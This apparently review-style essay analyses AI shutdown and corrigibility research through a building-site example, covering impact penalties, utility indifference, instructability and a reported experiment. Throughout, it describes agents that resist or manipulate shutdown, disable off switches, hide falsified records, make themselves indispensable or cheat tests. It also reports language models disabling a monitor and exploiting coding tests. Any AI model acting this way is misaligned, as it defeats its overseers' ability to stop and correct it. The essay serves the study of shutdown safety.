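The restriction can leave many tasks without a certified route. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, built a planner for wheeled robots that accepts a route only if it can prove that the robot will avoid obstacles and stop inside its goal. In one test, with a tolerance of 5 centimetres and 15 seconds to plan, it certified routes for 61 of 139 tasks, compared with 44 for the method it was built to improve on. Some of the other tasks may have been feasible, but the planner could not prove it in time. Zheng and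 colleagues also note that giving a robot no new command is safe only if it already has a valid stop from its current state.

### What the author did not foresee

Each of these proofs holds only under its stated assumptions. Römer and colleagues assume a maximum speed for moving objects and a limit on measurement error. Zheng and colleagues list six assumptions, including brakes that behave as specified and a map that covers all occupied space. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* uses traffic rules to predict where other road users could go, so a driver who breaks the rules may be somewhere the calculation excluded. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, warns that in such cases the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision.

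A fixed shutdown routine can be dangerous if it ignores the robot's surroundings. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies a humanoid robot that picks up an object, carries it across a room and puts it down. Its emergency routine returns it to a stable standing pose from almost any posture, but has no information about nearby objects. In about 30% of the states in a simulated test set, starting the routine led to a fall or a collision. In most of these failures, the upper body hit something while the legs stood still. The risk was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

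Sun and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict, from moment to moment, whether the routine would succeed. The network can trigger the stop before the robot reaches a state where stopping is dangerous. It recognised 89% of the unsafe states in the standard simulation, but only 75% when floor friction varied much more widely. On high-grip floors, the robot's feet could not slide a little as it stopped, so the sudden braking tipped it over. The training had not prepared the network for this kind of fall, and the routine had no step to prevent it.

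A designer can add a last resort for when no verified manoeuvre is available. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a control system for self-driving cars, brakes conservatively in that case, without the assurance of a verified manoeuvre. This is probably the best it can do, but the car then has the weakest guarantee in the situations its designers understood least.

Problems can also arise after the routine ends, if the agent is meant to continue operating. Conrad and colleagues extend Orseau and Armstrong's scheme with a function that decides when to hand control back. In their simulations, a drone avoided traffic using a memory of recent events, and another controller sometimes took over for a second or two. After control returned, the drone crashed in 15% of matched pairs of flights where it had not crashed without the interruption. Clearing its memory at the handover made things worse. Informing the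 drone when another controller had overridden it, and training it to use that information, reduced the figure to between 4% and 6%, depending on the design.

An interruption policy can depend on the whole history, so its designer can add a branch for every situation they think of. For example, the crane lowers the beam unless someone is standing underneath, in which case it swings the beam clear first, unless the wind is too strong. Eventually the site will be in a state that no branch covers, and the routine will follow the nearest rule whether or not it suits the situation. The formula would also allow the designer to replace the list of rules with a second planner that works out what to do from the state of the site. But that planner would need a goal, so the designer would still have to write a shutdown utility function.

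## Shutdown as a goal: making safe, undoing and handing over

A planner with a shutdown utility function, U_S, could handle states of the building site that no rule covers. If the wind picks up while the beam is over the street, the agent can use everything it knows about cranes to find a safe way to lower it. But if U_S contains a mistake, the agent will use the same knowledge to find whatever scores highest under the flawed function. That may be something the designer never imagined, whereas a fixed routine with a bad step does the same bad thing every time.

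### The half-pink car

Arbital's abort utility function is meant to get an agent to end its plans safely and with little impact. In Yudkowsky's car-painting example, if the owner aborts the job halfway through, the nanomachines destroy themselves and leave the car partly pink.

It isn't obvious whether the abort has finished. Yudkowsky wants the half-finished plan and the abort to have very little effect between them, which suggests stripping the paint. He also wants the abort to take as little further action as possible, which suggests leaving the car alone. With a car the difference is an afternoon's work. On a building site it can be months, so an abort utility function has to put a price on each. A simple version is:

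U_S = −(expected harm) − c × (hours active) − w × (distance from a baseline)

The baseline is a world that the designer picks for comparison, such as one where the agent never built anything. The weights c and w set the penalties for an extra hour and an extra unit of distance. The formula leaves out a reward for ending up off because that reward would not affect a choice between plans that all end with the agent off.

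### Four ways to close the building site

The agent on the building site has four options when someone presses the button. The numbers are invented.

| Wind-down | Expected harm | Hours active | Distance from a world where nothing was built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Lower the crane's load | 5 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Brace the structure | 1 | 48 | 105 |
| Dismantle everything | 3 | 2,000 | 5 |

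Bracing adds steel, so it leaves the site slightly further from the empty plot. Dismantling removes almost everything, but it carries more expected harm than bracing because demolition can injure people.

If U_S counts only harm, bracing is best. If it also includes a penalty of c per hour, the total penalty is 1 + 48c for bracing and 5 + 0.2c for lowering the load, so lowering the load is better once c exceeds 4/47.8, or about 0.084. Cutting the power becomes best only when c exceeds 225, because it saves just 12 minutes over lowering the load and adds 45 to the expected harm. Dismantling is never best, since it does more harm than bracing and takes longer.

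If the penalty is on distance, at a weight of 1, instead of on hours, the totals are 150 for cutting the power, 105 for lowering the load, 106 for bracing and 8 for dismantling. The agent therefore dismantles the building, which keeps the agent running for 12 weeks without a break. A much smaller weight would be enough, because dismantling beats bracing at any distance weight above 0.02. Adding back the hourly penalty can reverse this. With the distance weight still at 1, lowering the load beats dismantling once the hourly penalty exceeds about 0.049.

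The agent's estimates of harm are the same in every case, but whether it works for 12 minutes or 12 weeks depends on two weights and a baseline that somebody chose before the project began.

### Measuring what the agent changed

An agent would also need a way to calculate the distances. In his Stanford talk, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky considers adding up how much every variable in the agent's model of the world differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. But this sum would treat moving a heap of sand, which shifts many particles, as a bigger change than cutting a cable, which shifts few but may matter far more. Later researchers have mostly measured changes in what can still be done.

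Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their measure attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of side goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i is the total discounted reward the agent could expect on side goal i if it took the action and then did its best at that goal. The agent's overall reward is:

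R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the agent's actual task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). Suppose two side goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Dropping the beam would damage the crane and reduce one of them to 4. The penalty is 6, or 0.3 after dividing by the scale of 20. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, dropping the beam lowers the agent's reward by about 0.2.

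The side goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in small grid worlds and found that as few as five could keep the agent from causing side effects. Their explanation is that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, including goals nobody thought to list.

They also tested whether the agent would disable its off switch. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled it, because an agent can achieve more if it stays on. The full version, which planned several steps ahead, left the switch alone. The absolute value in its formula makes gains in ability count as impact too.

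This is encouraging for an agent at work, but the formula gives odd results in a shutdown goal. If ∅ means staying on and idling, switching off reduces every Q_i to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent loses λ. A reward of 1 for being off would outweigh a λ of 0.67, but with λ above 1 the agent would rather idle forever. If ∅ means being off, switching off carries no penalty, but the penalty for other actions is divided by a scale close to zero. Suppose the side goals are worth 0.1 in total if the agent does nothing and 20 if it stays on to brace the wall. The agent would lose 0.67 × 19.9/0.1, or about 133, by bracing it. Arbital's *Low impact* warns against impact penalties with denominators that can get close to zero, as this one seems to do in a wind-down.

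Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure which states of the world the agent can still bring about:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The current state is s and the baseline state is s′. R(s; x) is close to 1 if the agent could quickly get from s to another state x, and 0 if it could never get there. The sum runs over all |S| possible states. Suppose a site has four possible states, each with a reachability score of 0.9 from the baseline. If a collapse makes two of them unreachable and leaves the others unaffected, the distance is (0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45.

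Averaging over all states fixes a fault in a simpler measure, which is based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. That measure reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for leaving the world so that it could still complete many possible later tasks. In an environment without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability if the agent gets credit only for tasks that would have been possible by default. Keeping later tasks possible is close to what the owners of a half-built building want, since they may decide to finish it, sell it or clear the plot.

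The experiments are much simpler than a building site. In the largest test, an agent had to collect three coins in a small grid without pushing boxes into places they could never leave. Calculating the future-task reward exactly took too much memory, but with an approximation, the agent caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

### Freezing the world or restoring it

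Both measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters at least as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, although it was only supposed to walk past. On the building site, an agent that used the moment of the button press as its baseline would try to keep everything as it was at that moment. It would have a reason to stop the crew from packing up, and even to keep wet concrete from setting.

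A second possible baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. The agent lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt to break, because the vase is broken in the world without the agent. On the building site, the world without the agent is an empty plot, so this baseline favours demolition.

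Turner and colleagues introduced a baseline that compares each action with doing nothing at that step. With this baseline, the agent no longer interferes with the sushi or puts the vase back, but it may fail to clean up after itself. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent takes a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the baseline already includes the broken vase and the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

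The same applies to the wall on temporary props. If nobody braces it, it may fall, and a baseline that starts at the button press includes that fall. Krakovna and colleagues say that a baseline need not be safe, because the agent doesn't cause the bad things that happen by default. This is reasonable if the agent has done nothing since it was deployed, but it doesn't work for a baseline that starts at the press, because by then the agent has already built the wall.

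With a different baseline, the best action in the building-site example is bracing instead of dismantling. Suppose the distances from the world in which the agent simply stops at the press are 0 for cutting the power, 2 for lowering the load, 5 for bracing and 100 for dismantling. Adding the harms from the table gives totals of 50, 7, 6 and 103, so bracing has the lowest total. If U_S included only the distance and not the estimated harm, the best action would be cutting the power, which has a distance of 0, and the agent would leave the beam in the air.

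Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, illustrate the general point with a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. They call the design of safe baselines for such continuous tasks an open problem. One approach is to use a policy that experts know to be safe, though working one out can take a long time and isn't always possible. For a wind-down, this could be one of the fixed routines that Orseau and Armstrong's scheme allows. The agent would incur a penalty for departing from the routine, so it would depart only when it expected to prevent enough harm to outweigh the penalty. This seems a better starting point than an empty plot or an immediate stop.

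### Offsetting, chaos and stasis

Putting the vase back on the belt is an example of offsetting, where an agent undoes its own effects to reduce its measured impact. In an example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then takes steps to keep the world's death rate where it was. But closing the front door is also offsetting, and people would want the agent to do it. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by whether the effect is part of the task or only a means to it. The agent shouldn't undo saving the vase, because that was its task, but it should close the door, because opening it was only a way to get to the shops.

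They suggest relying on the task reward to make this distinction, by rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects in those states. Some tasks also have no finishing point. When a task does finish, an agent that keeps earning reward afterwards has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

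A shutdown goal makes this worse because the task reward is part of U_N, which no longer applies once the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the agent has completed two houses, where families now live, and is halfway through a third. If impact is measured as distance from an empty plot, all three houses count as impact. Unless the designer has written an exception, the distance term gives the agent no reason to spare the two occupied houses. Abortable plans have the same problem, since the designer must decide which of the agent's past plans an abort should apply to.

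Chaos causes a different problem, because a small movement of air today can completely change next year's weather. Almost anything the agent does may therefore count as an enormous change. If every action gets the same maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects the choice between them. Yudkowsky points out that the agent may then as well move the air molecules wherever they are useful to it. Lindner and colleagues expect that an agent with a heavy penalty might also refuse to act at all, which on the building site would mean leaving the beam on its hook. Reducing λ until the agent acts again could allow real damage. Measuring the world in less detail helps somewhat, but a storm is visible at any level of detail, and a more capable agent may need the detail to predict harm.

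An agent can also reduce its measured impact by keeping the rest of the world at the baseline. Arbital describes an AI that edits its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, and another that builds a weather-control system to keep its later actions from disturbing the weather. An agent that has to end up off can't keep the world at the baseline itself, so it would need to leave something running that could, which gives it a new reason to build something like the guard machine.

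Hiding the evidence of an action may be easier than undoing it. In the talk, Yudkowsky suggests that an agent might trick people into thinking it had done nothing. An agent that has falsified its load calculations could delete them just when investigators want to read them, because doing so would bring the world closer to one in which it never acted. The abort function is supposed to preserve the log files, but a distance measure counts logs as one more change to the world, so the designer has to protect them separately. Nayebi ranks low impact fourth of five aims, below deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, and truthfulness, and weights the aims so that a lower one can never outweigh a higher one. This should at least stop an agent from lying to reduce its impact.

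Setting λ is itself a problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent works, and gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could help with a decision the agent makes thousands of times. But an agent may have to wind down from a half-built tower only once, and nobody learns whether λ was right until the wind-down is over. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* compares three methods, including relative reachability, against three requirements: giving guarantees, coping with chaos and incomplete information, and allowing large effects where necessary. None meets all three.

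### Dangerous materials

Necessary large effects are a particular problem when the agent is responsible for something hazardous. Soares and colleagues warn, in only one sentence, that disposing of dangerous materials invites perverse solutions. Suppose there are 40 drums of solvent on the site and U_S deducts a point for each one that remains. The agent could arrange a licensed collection, which takes a week, but it could also avoid the deductions by pouring the solvent down the drain this afternoon or lifting the drums over the fence with the crane.

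The designer might then deduct points for solvent in soil or water, but the agent could burn it instead. If the designer penalizes burning too, the agent could bury the drums under the foundations. Arbital calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked neighbor". When a patch rules out the best plan, the next best is often a similar plan that the patch doesn't cover.

Much simpler systems already find solutions like this. Soares and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One of the winning designs met the target without being an oscillator, by using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

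An impact penalty would discourage the agent from using the drain, since a polluted river affects many future tasks. But it gives little help in deciding how much the agent should do about an existing hazard. Arbital gives the example of an AI told to shut down a nuclear power station. People would want it to lean heavily towards preventing a release of radioactivity, even if this took unusually large measures. Telling an unusually large precaution from an unusually large side effect requires some idea of which effects are bad, and impact measures were supposed to work without one.

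For most materials, the agent could do something less ambitious, such as leaving the drums locked in their shed and telling somebody they are there. This requires keeping the hazard contained for a short time, which is much easier to specify and check than getting rid of it.

### Handing over

The agent can treat much of the rest of the site in the same way. Arbital suggests a fallback for impact measures. If nobody manages to define which effects are acceptable, the agent could list a plan's large effects in order of size and ask its operators about them. At a shutdown, the list might include the wall on temporary props, the 40 drums, the steel due on Thursday, and the software still running on the crane. The people in charge would then decide whether to finish the building, brace it or take it down.

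The measure would need much less accuracy here than it would to choose between bracing and dismantling, because it only has to put the important items near the top. Giving too much weight to the weather would waste a minute of somebody's reading time, but missing the props would make the handover dangerous, so somebody should still inspect the site.

A handover also needs a person who is ready to take over. If a car returns control to a sleeping driver on a motorway, nobody is driving it. The agent has to reach a safe state before it gives up control, or at least a state that will stay safe until somebody arrives. It can't leave a crane's load hanging while people decide what to do, but an order for steel can probably wait.

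Rewarding the agent for a completed handover brings back the problems of specifying a goal. If U_S gives a point for a signature, the agent may do best by waking the night guard to sign a 90-page report. Arbital notes that when programmers can approve particular consequences, the agent may similarly try to influence what they approve. Judging the report by what inspectors find afterwards is probably safer, although an agent that knows what they usually check could still leave out the rest.

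The recipient might also be another agent. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing a flaw in impact measures when two AIs have the same task and each will take over if the other stops. Each calculates that the work would get done without it and so counts its own impact as almost nothing, although together they may change a great deal. An agent with a backup could therefore stop, let the backup finish the building, and report almost no impact. If the owners pressed the button to end the building work, the shutdown would have failed even though the agent scored well on the impact measure. The remedy is to choose a baseline in which the backup is off too, much as Carey and Everitt count an agent as shut down only when its subagents are off.

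### The reason for the stop

None of these arguments settles how heavily to penalize an hour of the agent's activity, because that depends on why somebody pressed the button. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem for a set of circumstances, C. The agent should shut down in C on request, not try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Unlike the 2015 desiderata, his definition allows the agent to encourage its own shutdown, since people might welcome that from an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe.

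His main interest is in whether an agent complies at all, and he concentrates on circumstances where carrying on would be catastrophic. But circumstances matter just as much to what the agent should do after the order, as the building-site numbers show:

- The money has run out and nobody distrusts the agent. At a cost of 0.01 an hour, bracing costs 1.48 and lowering the load costs 5.002, so the agent braces the wall.
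- The agent has falsified its load calculations. At a cost of 1 an hour, lowering the load costs 5.2 and bracing costs 49, so it lowers the load and stops.
- An intruder has taken control and wants to drop the beam on somebody. At a cost of 300 an hour, even the 12 minutes of lowering bring the total to 65, compared with 50 for cutting the power.

The reason for the shutdown can also affect the estimates of harm. If the agent's load calculations are wrong, its harm estimate of 1 for bracing is probably wrong too. If the true figure were 20, bracing would be worse than lowering the load, even if the agent's time were given no weight.

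The obvious solution is to let people give the reason when they order the stop. In Thorstad's own model, people can tell the agent how serious their concerns are before it acts, and it revises its expectations about what will happen if it carries on. He also reports that the DeepMind team eliminated resistance in the three models by explaining why they had to shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. This is evidence that models respond to reasons when deciding whether to stop, but choosing a wind-down to fit the reason is harder.

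People often press emergency buttons before they know what is wrong, so the agent also needs a default for a press without a reason. The example's numbers are invented, but when U_S counts harm and hours, lowering the load is the best choice for any penalty between about 0.084 and 225 per hour that the distrusted agent keeps running, a range of more than 2,500 to 1. A designer with only a vague idea of the right penalty could therefore be fairly confident in choosing a few minutes of making safe, followed by off. The two days of bracing could wait until somebody had explained the stop, and somebody other than the agent could do the work.

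## How a demanding shutdown changes behaviour before the button is pressed

Even if making the site safe takes only a few minutes, it depends on what the agent did much earlier. The agent can lower the beam promptly only if the crane's control software has a safe-stop mode, which the agent has to write, test and maintain during construction. This work has no benefit if nobody presses the button, so an agent could have an excellent shutdown utility function and still be unable to carry out the stop order when it comes.

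### Utility indifference and the missing safe-stop mode

Soares and colleagues found this fault in utility indifference, the correction that makes a pressed and an unpressed button worth the same to the agent. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores the outcome by U_N. If somebody does, it scores the outcome by U_S plus a correction, f:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's action before the press, and E stands for an expected value. The U_N term is a bonus equal to everything the agent expected to achieve with the button unpressed. The U_S term subtracts what it expected to get from shutting down. The expected total is the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. After a press, no further action can change the correction, so the agent does whatever scores highest on U_S.

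Now suppose the agent is writing the crane's software. A safe-stop mode takes a little time, which lowers the U_N score from 100 to 99.9. Without it, a stop order leaves the crane swinging, which scores −1,000 on U_S. (The numbers are invented.)

| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Correction f | Corrected score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safe-stop mode | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
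| Without it | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent expects 100 without the mode and 99.9 with it, however likely a press is, so it leaves the mode out. More generally, Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper shows that an indifferent agent skips a precaution if doing so gains anything on U_N, however much it loses on U_S.

A stricter shutdown goal, U_S, doesn't help. If the swinging crane scored −1,000,000, the correction would rise to 1,000,100 and the total would still be 100. The weights U_S gives to harm, hours and distance therefore affect only how the agent uses whatever equipment it happens to have when the order comes.

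Without the correction, the agent would write the mode, because with a 50% chance of a press it expects 49.95 points with the mode and −450 without it. But it would then lose 99.9 points if the button were pressed, so it would also have a strong reason to block the button. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between two of their desiderata, that the agent should keep its shutdown behaviour intact as it builds new systems and that it should otherwise pursue U_N. They leave open the question of how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying stoppable.

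Utility indifference can also lead an agent to arrange its own shutdown. In an example from the same paper, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it just watches the toss. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, which raises the expected U_N given no press to 10, so the agent builds the arm. An agent on the building site might arrange for a press whenever the price of steel goes up. Each press would start a wind-down that the agent had not prepared for, but the correction would keep the resulting losses from lowering its utility.

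### Scoring both states of the button

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a method that does make the agent prepare. A hidden mechanism very occasionally jams the button and, equally rarely, presses it. Only these rare cases count towards the agent's utility, which is U_N when the mechanism jams the button and U_S when the mechanism presses it. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to do so.

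Carey and Everitt call this causal indifference and write it as a sum:

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The "do" means that something outside the scenario sets the button's state, so the agent can't influence it. Software with the safe-stop mode now scores 99.9 + 0 = 99.9, and software without it scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent writes the mode.

Taylor's version weights U_N by q and U_S by 1 − q. In the crane example, the agent leaves out the mode only if q is above about 0.9999. The weight therefore controls how much normal work the agent will give up to be ready for a stop. Setting 1 − q near the real chance of a press seems a sensible starting point. With 1 − q at 1%, the scores are 98.9 with the mode and 89 without it.

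This readiness changes the agent's other decisions too. Taylor expects the agent to gather resources before people might press the button, and to put off important decisions until it knows whether they have. If the owners are due to decide on Friday, the agent might hire a second crane, which would be useful for building or dismantling, and delay pouring the foundations until Saturday. The more work U_S demands, the more the agent gains by keeping its options open. The delays could last much longer if people could press the button on any day, rather than at only one moment as in Taylor's design.

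The two problems in Taylor's title come from the imagined mechanism. First, the agent acts as though the button's position were unrelated to whether anybody pushes it, so someone with ordinary beliefs could offer it bets that it would accept and usually lose. The second problem, which Yudkowsky pointed out, is more dangerous. U_N counts only when the button has jammed, and in some of those cases people have tried the button and are now trying to stop the agent another way, such as with bombs in Taylor's example. The agent has a reason to prevent this, perhaps by manipulating the people involved. On the building site, it would have a reason to guard the main power cable.

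### The price of being ready

Soares and colleagues worry that an agent too concerned with being stoppable could keep verifying its own shutdown. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the safe-stop mode will fail, a failure scores −1,000, and each test lowers U_N by 0.1 and cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten. Under causal indifference with equal weights, the first test reduces the expected loss by 9 points and the second by 0.9. A third would reduce it by only 0.09, less than the 0.1 it takes from U_N, so the agent runs two tests and returns to work.

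With a penalty of 200 million, the agent would run eight tests, which is still tolerable. But if the designer put readiness above everything else, the agent would keep testing the crane and never lift a beam.

Large penalties are tempting because proofs of obedience require them. Carey and Everitt show that causal indifference can make an agent obey with certainty when U_S deducts k points if anything is still running after a stop order. k must exceed 2η/p, where η is the size of the best expected score on U_N and p is the chance that a less reliable plan fails to shut down. If η is 100 and the plan fails once in a million times, k must be above 200 million. The proof also assumes that some available plan never fails, which isn't true of any real crane.

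### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt then ask what an agent's behaviour would have to be like for people to be safe with it. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if a person orders a shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person orders a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue has a lower expected value for them than shutting it down.
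- Caution: the expected value of shutting the agent down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral baseline.

An agent that isn't cautious could meet the other conditions by making itself indispensable. Suppose it holds up the half-built wall with motorised props that only it can control. Switching it off is now worth −50 to the owners and keeping it on is worth −40, so vigilant owners don't press the button. The agent would obey if they did, so it is obedient and vigilance-ensuring, but the owners are still 40 points worse off than the baseline. Caution rules this out because shutdown is worth less than zero. A cautious agent has to use props that hold without it, or not start the wall.

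Together the conditions guarantee that people do no worse than the baseline on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person orders a stop and an obedient agent complies, so the person gets the value of shutdown. In all other cases, continuing is worth at least as much as shutdown. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution means that always shutting down is worth at least zero. For example, suppose shutdown is always worth 1, and continuing is worth 20 if the agent's load calculations are sound and −30 if they aren't. If the two cases are equally likely and the owner can tell them apart, the average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5.

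Caution is weaker than it sounds because it is an average. Suppose stopping is worth 5 for 90% of the working day but −20 for the 10% when a beam is in the air. The average is 2.5, so the agent counts as cautious even though pressing the button at the wrong moment could kill somebody. The robot controllers that always keep a verified stop ready meet a stricter standard, because they check each movement separately.

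These definitions also depend on whether "shut down" includes the wind-down. If it includes the responsible return of control that Carey and Everitt want, obedience requires a completed handover with probability 1, and an agent whose owner is asleep can't comply. If it only means that the agent and its subagents are off, obedience is much easier, but caution has to cover the props, the handover notes and everything else that makes being off acceptable. The narrower definition seems better, because an agent can spend months preparing for a safe stop but can't guarantee that someone will be available to take over.

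Vigilance and caution both refer to what people value, which designers don't know how to write down. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had the full human utility function could build an agent to maximise it. They suggest approximating caution with impact measures such as attainable utility preservation. Vigilance may be harder to approximate. In one of their examples, an agent can gain a little by manipulating its operator, who may then not ask for a shutdown they want. An agent with either kind of indifference manipulates the operator, who ends up on average a quarter of a point worse off than if the agent had shut down.

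### A minimum standard of readiness

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, keeps utility indifference and adds a separate rule about preparation. The test case is a simulated car factory in which the agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button. After that, it loses 2 for each petrol car and still earns 1 for each electric car. An uncorrected agent uses part of its capacity to lobby for a delay in the press. Holtman's correction, which the agent calculates when the button is pressed, stops the lobbying.

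But the corrected agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button. In one run, it invests in a better petrol line one step before the press and never gets to use it. In another, electric production will stop working a few steps after the press unless the agent makes one fewer car early on. It makes the car anyway, so the factory later stands idle.

Holtman's remedy deducts 10,000 points whenever the value the agent could still achieve under its shutdown goal falls below a set minimum. The deduction is part of the agent's normal reward, so the correction doesn't cancel it. With this rule, the agent gives up the car and keeps electric production running. Holtman adds a sixth desideratum to the 2015 list, that the agent should maintain the sensors and equipment it needs for a minimally successful shutdown.

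On the building site, this rule would lead the agent to write the safe-stop mode, and a minimum standard gives it less reason to keep perfecting that mode. The size of the penalty is still a concern. Holtman uses another deduction of 10,000 to discourage changes to the agent's reward function, and warns that too large a figure could lead the agent to build elaborate defences against giant meteorites. A very large readiness penalty could have the same effect.

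Somebody must also supply U_S, in a form the agent can evaluate at every step, and a figure for "minimally successful". This is easy in a factory where the shutdown goal is to make electric cars. For the building site, the designer would have to choose the weights for harm and hours before work began, and decide how poor a wind-down is still acceptable.

### A veto and a ranking

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an agent with two planners. One maximises U_N and acts as though the button will stay unpressed, whatever anyone does. The other maximises U_S and acts as though the button will certainly be pressed. If they don't agree on an action, the agent takes a default action, so the U_S planner can block actions even before the button is pressed. Because each planner is certain about the button, each will agree to give the other full control if it turns out to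 be wrong. Once the button's state is known, the agent follows U_S if the button was pressed and U_N if it wasn't.

Before the button is pressed, the U_S planner can veto any action that scores lower on U_S than the default. If the default scores −5, the planner rejects crane software without a safe-stop mode, which scores −1,000, and accepts software with one, which scores 0. The agent therefore prepares for shutdown without anyone having to assign a value to each precaution.

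The default action is hard to choose. Wentworth and Lorell think the obvious choice is to do nothing, but they point out that U_S must then rank some other action above doing nothing, or its planner will veto everything. This might work halfway through construction, when doing nothing would leave a beam in the air. But on the first morning the plot is empty, and nothing the agent could build would make a later shutdown easier, so a U_S that counts harm and hours would veto the whole project.

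A commenter raised a related objection using the example of an investment that costs 1 now and pays 10 at every later step. The U_S planner expects a shutdown before any of the payments arrive, so it seems to have a reason to refuse. The reply was that U_S need not count those costs and gains. That is fair, but somebody must then write a shutdown function that accounts for props and cranes, ignores money, and still ranks a building site above an empty field. The proposal assumes that both functions are available, and it gives the agent no reason to protect the button or the people who might press it.

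Nayebi ranks the agent's aims and puts the ordinary task last. The value of being off, u_o, appears only in the score for that task, so preparing for a good shutdown competes with finishing the building at the lowest rank, although the higher aim of limiting impact may help. Nayebi ranks people's ability to switch the agent off much higher, but that is different from their being glad of the result.

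Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit also depends on two assumptions from Carey and Everitt, vigilance and caution. In the multi-step version, caution requires only that an immediate shutdown from the starting state be worth at least zero. Shutting down on an empty plot easily meets this condition, but the condition doesn't cover the effects of a shutdown six months later, when the wall is up.

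The agent must propose each action and wait for approval, so a careful supervisor could refuse any crane software that lacks a safe-stop mode. But then the supervisor, rather than the agent, has to prepare for shutdown and know what to ask for. Nayebi's truthfulness aim penalises false messages, but not an agent's silence about the missing mode.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also describes the shutdown command as an "emergency stop" whose utility does not depend on what the agent is helping with. That assumption suits a switch that cuts the power to a computer, but on a building site the value of stopping depends heavily on what load the crane is holding.

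### A stop that the agent could refuse

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, treats a shutdown as one kind of change to the agent's goal. The method turns an ordinary goal into one that accepts such changes:

1. Give the agent the ability to refuse any change at no cost.
2. For each action, estimate how well the agent would do on its original goal if it took that action and refused all changes.
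3. Reward the agent with that estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, and have it consider only this immediate reward.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting changes.

*Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's plain-language account, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Suppose an agent can go straight to its target, which is worth 10 if it refuses any shutdown, or take a detour to disable the shutdown signal, which is worth 8. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting shutdown, going straight and accepting earns 10.1, more than any other choice. The detour is pointless because the agent can refuse shutdown without disabling the signal.

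Hudson tested the idea on three language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat. When the models had the goal of passing the tests and knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still tried to cheat about 90% of the time, because the method leaves the original goal in place. This is good evidence that a prompt can reduce resistance to shutdown, but these models had nothing to make safe before they stopped.

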